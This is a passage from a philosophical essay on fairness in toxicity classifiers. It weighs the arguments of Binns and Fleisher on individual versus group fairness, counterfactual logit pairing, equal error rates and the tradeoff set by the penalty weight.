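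If people do attack gay people more often, the labels are sound and equal error rates are a reasonable goal. Individual fairness then requires equal scores only where a swap doesn't change how abusive the text is. Under either explanation, an individual and a group measure agree, but it would be a mistake to combine measures that rest on opposite explanations. This supports Binns, so a developer should examine the labels before choosing between CLP and equal error rates.

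Agreement about causes does not always remove the conflict. Suppose everyone accepts the labels, but attacks on one group are more often veiled and therefore harder to detect. A classifier that treats similar texts alike will miss more attacks on that group. The developer could raise the score of every comment that names the group, as in Binns's example of the entrance test. That would catch more of the attacks, but also flag more harmless comments and give swapped texts different scores. The principles may be compatible, but the developer still has to decide whether the extra errors affect authors or readers.

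Binns also separates individual fairness from individual justice, the idea that each case deserves judgement on its own merits. Classifiers do not provide individual justice, because they score each comment by generalising from earlier ones. If a site removes a comment because it uses a word in an unusual way, the author needs to be able to appeal to a person, even if the pair gap is smaller.

### Similar treatment as one test among several

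Fleisher goes further than Binns and denies that similar treatment defines fairness. Besides the cases of equally bad treatment, he argues that the definition is circular, because deciding which individuals are similar requires first judging which differences it is fair to consider. The baseline of Garg and colleagues illustrates this. It satisfies Dwork and colleagues' condition for the "gay" and "straight" sentences if someone sets the distance between them at 0.96. The moral judgement that the distance should be close to zero makes the scores unfair.

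A defender of individual fairness can reply that a similarity measure still helps people apply such judgements consistently, and Fleisher finds this reply promising. Once people agree that two sentences deserve the same score, CLP can apply that judgement to thousands of comments. Equal error rates have comparable weaknesses. A classifier that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0 for every group, so it satisfies equality of odds. Error rates also depend on the raters' moral judgements. Fleisher accepts that no group measure is sufficient either, and recommends using individual and group measures together. For a toxicity classifier, a large pair gap on harmless sentences is good evidence of unfairness, but a small gap is not enough to show that the classifier is fair.

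His last objection is that some values have no common scale. An admissions committee might be unable to choose between a student with a record of charity work and one who has won science prizes, and still be unable to choose if the second student's test score rises by 20 points. If both versions of the second student are as close to the ideal as the first student, they must be equally close to it. But the higher score clearly brings one of them closer, so no numerical distance can represent all three judgements.

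CLP partly avoids this problem because each pair requires only a yes-or-no judgment about whether two texts deserve the same score. But the problem returns when a developer chooses the penalty weight, λ, and so decides how much abuse detection to give up for more equal treatment of swapped texts. People who care about both may reasonably disagree about this tradeoff.
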